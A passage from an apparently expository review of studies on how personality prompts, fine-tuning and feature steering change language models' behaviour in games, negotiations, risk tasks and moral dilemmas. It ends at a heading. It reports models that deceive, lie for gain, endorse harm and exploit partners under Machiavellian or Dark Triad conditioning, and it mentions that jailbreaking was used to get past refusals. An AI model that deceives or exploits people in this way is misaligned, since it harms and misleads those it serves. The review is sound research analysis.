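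The effect also differed between versions of the same model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was much more sensitive to the "most agreeable" prime than the May 2024 version, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the same two people play repeatedly, more agreeable people tend to cooperate more.

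*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ten-round games. Each model played 100 games against each of five fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and grim trigger cooperated until the model first defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

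The researchers measured each model's Big Five scores. They then put those scores into the prompt, with a sentence describing each one, and set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When they set it to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating entirely against every opponent, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less. Changing the other four traits made little difference, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

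A fall in cooperation to zero is far larger than the human correlation between agreeableness and cooperation implies. GPT-4o's measured agreeableness was 4.27, so setting it to 1 lowered it by about 4.5 human standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.20, a drop of that size would reduce cooperation by about 0.9 standard deviations.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain how the primed models played. The models had instructions to get as many points as possible in the long run. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects in all ten rounds earns 5 points in the first and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates earns 30. The models therefore gave up more than half the available points by playing as the prime described.

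The wording of the prime makes this less surprising. It described a score of 1 as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational" and a score of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting". The two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the prompt told the model to consider its traits when making decisions. The descriptions of the other traits covered things like orderliness or a preference for solitude, which have no obvious bearing on either move.

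This also weakens the conclusion that the other traits hardly matter. When the researchers changed neuroticism or openness, they left agreeableness at its measured level of about 4.3, so the prompt still described the model as "generally cooperative and trusting". That description may have kept cooperation high whatever the other traits were set to. A fairer test would omit agreeableness from the prompt or set it to the middle of the scale.

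The same sentence affected the comparison with unprimed models. In one condition, Sakai and colleagues told each model its own measured scores. Telling GPT-5 its agreeableness score meant telling it that it was cooperative. Cooperation stayed the same or rose in this condition. Without the scores, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. With them, it cooperated almost all the time with the three opponents that rewarded cooperation.

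Even so, high-agreeableness primes didn't work as a simple instruction to cooperate. They made GPT-4o cooperate so much more with the random and always-defecting opponents that its average score was its lowest in any personality condition. GPT-5's cooperation with those opponents changed much less. It still used its opponent's behaviour to decide when cooperation was worthwhile, whereas under the low-agreeableness prime the opponent made no difference to its choices.

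*Scientific Reports* later published the study. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, quotes the researchers as saying that the models "did not exhibit clearly exploitative behavior", even with altered personalities. That is hard to reconcile with their preprint, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round against an opponent that always cooperated.

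A similar pattern appears without a persona in the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations while it runs. Steering towards agreeableness made models easier to exploit, and steering towards agreeableness or conscientiousness made them lie less when they could communicate before acting. The prompt's vocabulary can't fully explain effects like these, but they still depend partly on wording, because researchers usually find such directions by comparing a model's activations on contrasting texts.

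Character sketches had much weaker effects in a game with the same payoffs. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Portuguese characters to four small open models. They played 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini, and the two players talked before every choice. Both players chose to split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, cooperated almost regardless of the character, even though the characters included a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a student who acts for his own advantage without remorse.

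Leon and colleagues used another language model to group the characters by Big Five traits. The highly agreeable and the highly conscientious characters cooperated most consistently. The group that split least often contained only two characters, one who analyses everything with detachment and one who loves risk. The experiment had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether the sketches raised or lowered cooperation overall. The conversations may also have helped keep cooperation high, whatever the sketch described.

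### Negotiation

A model has more freedom in a negotiation than in a choice between two moves, because it must decide what to offer and how to argue for it. In 2024, Huang and Hadfi simulated negotiations between agents with assigned personality traits, and later researchers built on their approach. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gave its buyers and sellers Big Five profiles to control for personality while studying another influence on prices. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) varied extraversion and agreeableness in simulated job candidates, then scored whether the negotiations ended in agreement and how the points were divided.

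*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared models with people in buyer-seller disputes. No personality trait significantly predicted the human negotiators' scores. Traits had clear effects in the models, where higher agreeableness led to lower scores. For GPT-4, the agreeableness coefficients were −2.62 as a buyer and −3.32 as a seller. Unlike people, GPT-4 and Gemini were also more likely to walk away when their personality differed greatly from their partner's.

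These primes changed outcomes, but they made personality matter more than it does among people. Someone using such agents to forecast human negotiations would predict that agreeable people get worse deals, which the human data did not reliably show.

In the simulated hiring negotiations of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), extraversion strongly increased the conversation's warmth and the amount of positive language. Both measures describe how an agent talks, so they don't show whether extraversion changes the salary it accepts.

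### Risk-taking with feedback

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared three ways of priming an attitude to risk. In each of 120 rounds, their agents, all copies of Llama 3.3 70B, chose one of nine locations. Location x was worth x² points, so the farthest was worth 81, but farther locations also had a higher chance of a predator attack, which took away 10 points. The agents had to learn these chances from experience.

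The researchers summarised each agent's choices by fitting a model in which the value of a location is

Q(x) = V(x) · r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

V(x) is the agent's estimate of the probability that location x is safe, and r(x) is its reward. The agent is risk-averse when the exponent θ is below 1, risk-neutral when it is 1 and risk-seeking when it is above 1. For example, suppose location 5 is safe 60% of the time and location 9 only 20%. When θ is 1, their values are 11 and 8.2, so the agent prefers location 5. When θ is 1.4, their values are about 44 and 74, so it prefers location 9. Two other parameters describe how quickly the agent learns and how far it generalises from one location to its neighbours.

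The researchers tested three kinds of prime. The first stated an attitude and an intention, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option". They based it on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which specific intentions predict actions. The second named the disposition directly, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". The third used Big Five statements. Each kind had five levels, with ten agents at each level.

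| Kind of prime | Rank correlation of level with θ | Range of average θ | Range of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0.92 | 0.00–1.34 | 0.10–0.73 |
| Named disposition | 0.93 | 0.00–1.35 | 0.20–0.95 |
| Big Five statements | 0.88 | 0.07–0.92 | 0.59–1.00 |

All three kinds of prime changed behaviour in the intended order. The Big Five statements produced a much narrower range of behaviour, and even the strongest left the average agent slightly risk-averse. We would expect this if primes work better the more directly they address the choice.

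Okada and colleagues also object that the Big Five statements altered the learning parameters, which should have stayed the same. But in their own figures, the other two kinds of prime altered these parameters too. The learning rate varied least under the Big Five, and the generalisation parameter varied by about 0.7 under all three.

Some of this variation probably comes from fitting the learning parameters. In a larger test of the attitude-and-intention primes, agents given the two most cautious primes chose location 1 in every round. An agent that never moves gives almost no information about how it learns, so its fitted learning parameters mean little.

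The same test included a prime that told the agent to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. This describes risk neutrality, but the agents' average θ was 0.33, which is clearly risk-averse. The researchers kept this prime as their "averse" persona. The result shows why a prime's effect has to be measured rather than inferred from its meaning.

In the main experiment, the chosen primes had large effects. Agents with the averse, neutral and risky personas chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2 when they played alone, and predators caught them in 15%, 27% and 58% of rounds. The researchers then put the agents in pairs, whose joint location was the midpoint of their two choices. Partners moved towards each other, as people do. The more cautious agent moved further, whereas in human pairs the bolder partner did.

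In both this task and the card task used by Han and colleagues, the model was told to earn as many points as it could, so that instruction alone can't explain why a prime had a clear effect in only one of them. But a model can answer the card task by arithmetic, whereas agents in the foraging task had to judge an unknown danger from a few outcomes, which left more room for their attitude to risk to affect their choices.

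### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Choice | Comparison | Link between prime and choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Change a moral answer | High agreeableness with neutral | Indirect | Small and inconsistent |
| Han and colleagues | Number of cards to turn | High self-regulation with neutral | Indirect | None detected |
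| Zakazov and colleagues | Accept or reject an offer | Nine levels of agreeableness or openness | Closer for agreeableness | Clear; openness opposite to people |
| Zakazov and colleagues | Stop giving shocks | Both extremes of agreeableness with no prime | Indirect | Large; opposite to people |
| Sakai and colleagues | Cooperate or defect | Agreeableness at 1 or 5 | Almost names the move | Up to complete defection |
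| Okada and colleagues | How far to go for a reward | Five levels of Big Five statements | Indirect | Clear, but narrower than with direct wording |

The baseline is probably an important part of the explanation, because a high prime has less room than a low one to change a model that is already agreeable. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated much less when its agreeableness was set to 1, but at 5 it behaved about as it did when the researchers changed other traits. If they had tested only the high prime on that model, they might have reported little effect, as Han and colleagues did after testing no low primes. The Milgram results are an exception, because in all three models the high prime moved the teacher further from the baseline than the low one did.

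How closely the prime matches the choice also helps explain the results. The most extreme change came from describing the model as competitive or cooperative in a game where it had to cooperate or defect. Okada and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the kind of prime within one task and one model, but their Big Five comparison had only ten agents per level.

A match between words cannot fully explain the effect. The Milgram primes were modelled on Serapio-García and colleagues' list for high agreeableness, which includes "cooperative". Read literally, that word implies that the teacher should obey the experimenter, yet GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers stopped early. The prime seems to have affected the choice through a broader idea of a kind person, which overrode the more literal reading.

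Differences between models are harder to assess. Half of the 12 models tested by Han and colleagues had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models may be worse at working out what a trait implies for an unfamiliar task. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, whose behaviour changed dramatically in the obedience and cooperation studies, but their pooled regressions can't show whether its sycophancy changed.

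One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would give the same models high, low and neutral agreeableness primes, with and without mention of cooperation, and run every version on both the sycophancy test and the prisoner's dilemma. If low primes also changed sycophancy, the near-null result would be largely due to the choice of baseline. If primes that don't mention cooperation didn't change choices in the prisoner's dilemma, the earlier result there would be due more to the wording than to the trait.

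## Do Dark Triad traits make a model exploit, harm or deceive?

Dark Triad prompts and training make models choose more selfish and harmful options, at least in hypothetical situations. The evidence that they make models deceive is weaker. Researchers have also had little success producing one dark trait without the other two.

A low-agreeableness prime made GPT-4o and GPT-5 defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. The Dark Triad adds manipulation and indifference to other people's suffering, so it is more directly relevant to safety. Popa and colleagues showed that models can produce high Dark Triad scores on request, but few researchers have tested what choices models make under such prompts.

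### A Machiavellian prompt from 2023

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In one task, the model imagined being in a house with somebody who wanted to see an expensive object. The model was the only one told which room held the object, and it chose which room to recommend. In another task, it chose which of two boxes to label as containing the object. Neither task gave the model a reason to mislead anyone.

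Each model answered 240 versions of each task, with and without a prefix meant to induce Machiavellianism. The table shows how often it chose the misleading option.

| Model and task | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommend a room | 9% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, label a box | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4, recommend a room | 0.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4, label a box | 23% | 91% |

These changes are large, but the prefix was not really a personality prime, because it described a situation in which the model's wealth was at stake and other people were its rivals. In it, Hagendorff also invited unethical strategies and asked the model to write about 100 words on how it would get its way. This plan stayed in the conversation while the model did the task. Because both models tended to refuse, Hagendorff added jailbreaking techniques, which are ways of getting past refusals. Any of these elements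 could have caused the changes.

Confusion may also explain some of the increase. A model that picked at random between two options would choose the misleading one about half the time, and ChatGPT's rates with the prefix were 53% and 49%. Hagendorff put answers that missed the question in a separate category, so 50% is only an approximate benchmark. GPT-4's 91% in the labelling task is much harder to explain as guessing.

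Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that when a model deceives after a prompt gives it a selfish objective, this shows only that it can work out how to serve that objective, not that it has a deceptive aim of its own. The other person in the house would be misled whether or not the model had such an aim. The objection therefore limits what Hagendorff's experiment implies about the models' dispositions, but doesn't undermine the claim that the prefix changed their choices.

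Shkolnikov also proposes testing whether a false answer is strategic by checking whether the model favours it more when there is something to gain from misleading somebody. Without the prefix, Hagendorff's models chose the misleading option 17% of the time on average, although there was nothing to gain. Hagendorff took this as a sign of slight misalignment, but by Shkolnikov's test it could just as well be error.

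### Selfish offers and moral dilemmas

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of dark prompts, but it covers a single game. It gave 17 open models one of five levels of the Dark Factor, a scale for the selfishness that the dark traits share. The descriptions ranged from someone who puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and is willing to harm or manipulate others.

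The models played a one-round ultimatum game with €40, in which the proposer could offer an even split or keep €32. The share of even splits fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest.

Hilbig and Thielmann had already run this game with 4,166 people. Each extra point on their Dark Factor score multiplied the odds of an even split by 0.51. The models' rate of even splits fell from 91% to 17% over four steps, which multiplies the odds by about 0.38 per step. If one step of the prompt corresponds to one point on the human scale, the effect was somewhat stronger in the models than in people. The wording probably contributed, since a prompt about fairness nearly names one of the two offers.

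When the models were responders, they accepted €8 about 80% of the time whatever their level, but their written justifications changed. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts altered the models' language but not their motivation. A simpler explanation is that a selfish responder should accept €8 because the alternative is nothing, while a cooperative one may accept so that both players get something. If both descriptions favour accepting, a flat acceptance rate is weak evidence that the prompt had no influence on the decision.

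The flat rate differs from the human data. Ferraz and colleagues describe the human result inconsistently, but they quote an odds ratio of 0.40 per point for accepting the offer, which means that people with darker personalities rejected it more often.

Other human data show a weaker link between dark traits and selfishness. *The Dark Triad and framing effects predict selfish behavior* reports that 52.1% of high scorers defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 40.1% of low scorers. Less explicit personas can also have little effect on models. In the game run by Leon and colleagues, fewer than 11% of rounds ended with one player stealing and the other splitting. Five of the 20 characters were self-interested or suspicious by disposition, but none had a Dark Triad profile.

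Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues used moral dilemmas to test the traits separately. They compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, according to *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds newsletter article by a psychologist who helped create one of the questionnaires they used. Their method separates the effects of moral norms, consequences and a general preference for inaction on a moral choice.

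People with darker traits were less sensitive to norms. Dark prompts moved the models in the same direction but much too far, reducing their sensitivity to norms almost to zero. Prompts for Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism produced much the same answers, even though the researchers had given the models background on how the traits differ. So if a narcissism prompt increases harmful choices, we may learn little about narcissism, because the model may simply be playing a bad person.

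### Training on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, instead of using a persona prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so its effects last after the training text is gone.

Lulla and colleagues trained the models on statements from personality questionnaires, each paired with the most extreme answer indicating the dark trait. They used 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, and combined all three sets for a composite version. Half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half were "strongly disagree", so that the models could not simply learn to agree. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers.

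They then gave each version the same 20 moral dilemmas five times. In half of the dilemmas, the harmful act is wrong both by its consequences and by moral rules. In the other half, the harm serves a greater good, so the two standards conflict. Another six trials tested honesty. The model knew the payoffs of two options and sent a message to a receiver who didn't know them. In three trials, a lie benefited the model at the receiver's expense. In the other three, the truth helped the receiver with little or no loss to the model.

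| Training | Harm endorsed, both theories reject it | Harm endorsed, theories conflict | Self-serving lies (of 3) | Helpful truths (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

Every dark version endorsed more harm and told more lies, even though the models had little training and none of it instructed them to harm or deceive anyone. The training for Machiavellianism is similar to the test, because questionnaires for that trait directly cover manipulation and dishonesty. The narcissism questionnaire is mostly about self-importance, leadership and admiration, so the rise in harm endorsement after narcissism training is better evidence of generalisation.

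Psychologists have a simple way of interpreting the two kinds of dilemma together. Suppose a respondent decides by consequences with probability U, and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability D. Then

P(reject harm | both theories reject it) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm | theories conflict) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Before training, the average rejection rates were 0.777 and 0.504, so U was 0.27 and D was 0.69. For the composite version, the rates were 0.557 and 0.281, so U barely changed, at 0.28, but D fell to 0.39. On this reading, the training made the models' answers depend less on avoiding harm, but no more on serving the greater good.

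The same pattern would appear if the model were generally more willing to endorse whatever the dilemma proposed, since that would raise both rates. The balanced training answers make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The trained models may also have been answering at random, because Lulla and colleagues report that they overfitted to short answers and became worse at following instructions. Guessing would pull every endorsement rate towards 50% and every honesty count towards 1.5, so it can't explain why harm endorsement rose from 50% to about 70% when the theories conflicted. It also fits the composite version's honesty results badly, because self-serving lies rose by 0.41 while helpful truths fell by only 0.10, a pattern that looks somewhat strategic by Shkolnikov's test.

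The narcissistic version looks much less so. Its self-serving lies rose by 0.59 and its helpful truths fell by 0.60, leaving both counts fairly close to 1.5. It told the most lies but may also have been the most careless.

### How human are the profiles?

Lulla and colleagues also claim that the trained models mirrored the profiles of people with dark traits. They gave questionnaires and a broader set of tasks to 318 people, of whom 277 provided complete data for the main analysis. The profiles were broadly similar, since both darker people and darker models tended to report less concern for others' suffering, but the models mostly did not reproduce the differences between traits seen in people.

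The Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training data, shows the problem.

| Training | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever their training. Machiavellianism training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathy training did. This may be partly because OpenAI's usage policies excluded 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements from the GPT models' training. Still, the pattern resembles the generic bad character that Wubuli and colleagues produced with prompts.

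The behavioural parallels between people and models are also weak. Lulla and colleagues used a regression that discards weak predictors to find which measures went with each trait in people. For Machiavellianism, the standardised coefficient was 0.13 for endorsing harm that serves a greater good and 0.01 for endorsing harm that doesn't. The Machiavellian models, by contrast, endorsed more pointless harm than any other version, but were level with the composite and psychopathic versions when the harm had a purpose. Lulla and colleagues describe this as strategic moral flexibility, but strategic reasoning should take into account whether harm achieves anything.

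Lying predicted narcissism in people, and the narcissistic models lied most. But the regression for narcissism had a cross-validated R² of −0.09, so it predicted new people's scores worse than assigning everybody the average would. For psychopathy, the regression kept only gender, age and self-reported empathy, and no behavioural task. The psychopathic models nonetheless endorsed harm in half of the dilemmas where the harm served no purpose.

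One parallel between the models and people holds up reasonably well. Narcissism training raised the models' self-reported ability to read emotions from 3.62 to 4.16, and narcissistic people also rated themselves higher on it. But both results come from questionnaires, and narcissists have an obvious reason to rate their own abilities highly.

### Steering internal features

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered the activations of Llama 3.3 70B using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by the kind of text that activates it.

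Berg and Lulla used two methods to choose which features to strengthen. In the contrast method, the model responded to 140 questionnaire statements as a dark persona and again as a kind one. They selected three features that were more active in the dark responses and had labels about manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. In the label method, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". They also tested a Machiavellian prompt without steering.

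The main behavioural measure was a set of 12 described situations, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean darker choices. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Condition | Short Dark Triad | 12 situations | Harm endorsed, both theories reject it | Harm endorsed, theories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features strengthened | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
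| Contrast features reversed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features strengthened | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Strengthening the contrast features made the model more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work. Both answers rose from 2 to 4. Across the 12 situations, the average changed by 0.77 points. Berg and Lulla report a d of 10.62 for this change, which is that large only because the five runs were nearly identical.

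Features chosen by their labels raised the self-report score without changing the model's decisions in the 12 situations. In Berg and Lulla's moral dilemmas, however, these features raised harm endorsement about as much as contrast features did. The dilemmas therefore don't support their conclusion that label features change only how a model describes itself, while contrast features also change its decisions.

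The dilemmas may not be a good measure of dark traits. Reversing the contrast features should have made the model kinder, but harm endorsement rose from 20% to 40% in one set and 36% in the other. An answer counted as endorsing harm if it scored at least 4 out of 5, and when the contrast features were strengthened, every endorsed item scored exactly 4. A fairly small disturbance could therefore have raised answers to the threshold.

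Even the 12 situations are closer to self-report than to action, because every test used a system prompt telling the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should reply with one digit. The difference between the two kinds of feature may therefore reflect whether the questions were abstract or concrete.

Berg and Lulla also tested the three contrast features one at a time. The manipulation feature mostly affected exploitation, while the feature for acting without consequences also increased aggression and callousness. This is some evidence that different features affect different antisocial choices. The three features together produced an increase of 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 total of their separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although Berg and Lulla say the combined effect was larger than the sum.

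### Did deception really stay the same?

*Exploitation Without Deception* reports that steering increased exploitation but had no effect on deception. Berg and Lulla suggest that deception may depend on separate mechanisms that safety training has protected. Their evidence comes from a sender-receiver game, similar to the one in the fine-tuning study, and from two of the 12 situations.

The game can't support the claim. The model gave identical answers in every condition, including under a prompt that described it as someone who manipulates others for personal gain. Berg and Lulla then swapped the payoffs of options A and B as a check, and the model still recommended B. If it recommends B regardless of its payoff, its messages show neither honesty nor deceit, and the game could hardly have revealed an effect of steering. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the seven models in the fine-tuning study,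 so similar habits may have affected the figures for lying there.

The two deception situations, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, are better evidence. Both scored 1, the minimum, with and without steering. We can infer from the average across all twelve situations that the Machiavellian prompt raised both scores. If both had stayed at 1 and the other ten had reached 5, the maximum, the average would have been 52/12, or 4.33. It was 4.83, so both deception scores must have risen to at least 3.

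So the answers to these two questions can change, but steering didn't change them. This gives some support for separating exploitation from deception, though only from two questions put to one model. The steering was also much weaker than the prompt overall, and stronger steering might have changed the answers. Berg and Lulla couldn't easily test this, because strengthening five features instead of three made the model fail to answer most of the situations.

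### What each method shows about causes

All three methods are controlled experiments, but they differ in what else changes along with the trait.

A prompt is the easiest treatment to vary and remove, but its words stay in the model's context during the task. In Llama 3.3 70B, the Machiavellian prompt moved scores on the 12 situations by 3.45 points, more than four times as much as steering did. Although the prompt was the strongest intervention, it isn't the best evidence of a trait, because a model told that it manipulates others can answer a question about manipulation by repeating that description.

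Fine-tuning rules out that explanation, because no description of the trait is present at the test. But it also changes the model in unintended ways, such as the loss of instruction-following that Lulla and colleagues report. Their light versions are a good control for this, because they were trained on the same statements and answer format, with opposite answers. If the dark and light versions differ in how much they endorse harm, the format can't be the reason. Lulla and colleagues put more weight on comparing the dark versions with models that weren't fine-tuned, which doesn't rule out the effects of training itself.

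Steering also leaves the prompt unchanged, and researchers can adjust its strength. With the contrast features, the score on the 12 situations rose from 1.38 to 1.60 at half strength and 2.15 at full strength, as we would expect if the features affected those choices. But the features came from comparing two prompted personas, and the dark one included instructions to exploit and deceive, so the features may represent playing a villain as much as any trait.

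Researchers can also build the behaviour in directly, which says even less about traits. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, trained agents to play text adventure games and added a bonus to any action that a separate classifier judged typical of a trait:

adjusted value = learned value + γ × classifier rating

The rating is −1, 0 or 1, and γ sets the strength of the bonus. An agent with a bonus for psychopathic actions will favour them by design, so the experiment can test only the consequences of those actions. The high-psychopathy agents averaged 6.0 in the games, compared with 5.6 for agents without a personality and 5.3 for low-psychopathy agents.

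Apart from those games, nearly all the evidence on dark traits comes from single hypothetical choices. Lulla and colleagues left the gambling and resource-control games out of their model tests because single-turn questions can't reproduce feedback from one move to the next. A model given dark traits that endorses exploitation in a one-line answer might behave differently over many rounds with a partner who can retaliate.

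## Is it the trait or the wording that changes behaviour?

Much, but not all, of what looks like an effect of personality comes from the wording of the prime. When researchers replace hostile adjectives with neutral ones, or rules of conduct with descriptions of character, the prime usually still changes behaviour, but by less. The size of the remaining effect depends on the model and the task.

### Three explanations

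A prime such as "You are unkind, selfish and uncooperative" could change behaviour in three ways. The model may take on a disposition, inferring what a disagreeable person is like and choosing as that person would. It may follow an implied instruction, treating "uncooperative" as a request to refuse deals. Or it may react to the hostile words themselves, even when they describe someone else. Words like "unkind" and "selfish" are loaded because they express moral disapproval as well as naming a trait.

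These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the prompt or the task.

| Change | Disposition | Implied instruction | Hostile words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same trait in neutral words | Effect stays | Effect stays only if the new words still suggest the action | Effect disappears |
| Use a task in which the trait matters but the prime names none of the choices | Effect stays, in the direction the trait implies | Effect disappears | Model becomes more hostile, whatever the trait implies |
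| Say that an uninvolved stranger has the trait | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Much of the effect stays |
| Replace the prime with a direct order | Behaviour differs from that under the prime | Behaviour is the same | Behaviour differs, if the order is polite |

All three may be partly true of the same prime, so a single test will often give a mixed result.

Words about a stranger could plausibly affect a model's choices, since something similar happens in simpler tasks. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models openings such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The models' answers about Michael tended to be closer in meaning to koalas than their answers without the sentence about Henry. In four models, the effect was stronger when the names differed than when they matched. The researchers also asked models to guess a person's gender.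 Saying that the person had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store shifted the guesses 73% as much as saying that the person had shopped there.

Most of these models were small, and results from sentence completion may not carry over to tasks like dividing money. Personality experiments could still use the method as a simple control, by putting the hostile adjectives in the prompt but applying them to someone who has no part in the task.

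### Loaded adjectives in teams of agents

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested loaded wording directly. Every agent in a team received the same prime. Teams of three programmed a game, teams of five developed a research idea, and pairs of one buyer and one seller bargained over a product.

The loaded prime listed seven adjectives, each preceded by "very", including "unkind", "selfish", "cold" and "uncooperative". The neutral paraphrase described the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and as preferring efficiency to diplomacy. For coding and research, a judge model counted the milestones each team completed. For bargaining, the measure was the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

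| Task and model | No prime | Loaded adjectives | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Research, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
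| Bargaining, GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining, DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Bargaining, Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

The paper reports two of its baselines inconsistently. Claude's rate of deals without a prime is 40% in the summary table but 31% in the text and the detailed results. The lower figure is more credible because it fits the confidence interval printed beside it, 22–40%. DeepSeek's coding baseline is 12.1 in one table and 10.7 in another, so its drop under the loaded prime was either 27% or 18%.

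In coding, the loaded prime significantly reduced milestones only for Grok-3. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that a program has to satisfy fixed rules and specifications however badly its writers get on. They may be right, but the coding results are too imprecise to show that the prime had no effect. GPT-4o's estimated loss was half a standard deviation, with an interval from a small gain to a loss of about one and a half standard deviations. The judge's ratings of code quality can't show whether the prime made GPT-4o's code worse, because the code scored 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, even without a prime.

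The answer depends on the model. With the neutral paraphrase, GPT-4o lost only 23% as many milestones as it did with the loaded adjectives, so hostile wording probably explains most of its decline. Grok-3 and DeepSeek still lost 89% and 93% as many, so hostile wording can explain very little of theirs.

How much the loaded wording matters in bargaining depends on how we measure the effect. The neutral paraphrase lowered GPT-4o's rate of deals by 21 percentage points and the loaded adjectives lowered it by 36, so the paraphrase kept 58% of the effect. But the paraphrase divided the odds of a deal by about 3, while the loaded adjectives divided them by about 58. The second figure is very rough because it rests on one deal in 100 negotiations. The paraphrase clearly had an effect of its own, since the 95% interval for its 21-point drop is about 9 to 33 points if the negotiations were independent.

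### Did the agents just refuse?

An agent that reads "uncooperative" as an order to refuse would also make few deals. Keluskar and colleagues therefore added a control in which they told agents to keep making proposals but never finalise a deal. They compared how often agents moved away from their opening offer.

| Model | No prime | Loaded adjectives | Never-accept order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
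| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |

GPT-4o's disagreeable agents haggled almost as much as unprimed ones and then declined to close the deal. DeepSeek's disagreeable agents became much more stubborn about price, but ordering its agents not to accept a deal did not change how they haggled. So in DeepSeek, the loaded prime had a different effect from this particular order.

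That is some evidence against the instruction explanation, but it rules out only one instruction. An agent could instead have read the adjectives as an order to bargain hard or to distrust the other side. The control also failed for Claude. In that condition, Claude never moved from its opening offer and ended negotiations in the first turn, although the prompt told it to keep proposing. Claude's disagreeable agents moved in 36% of runs.

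### What the paraphrase left out

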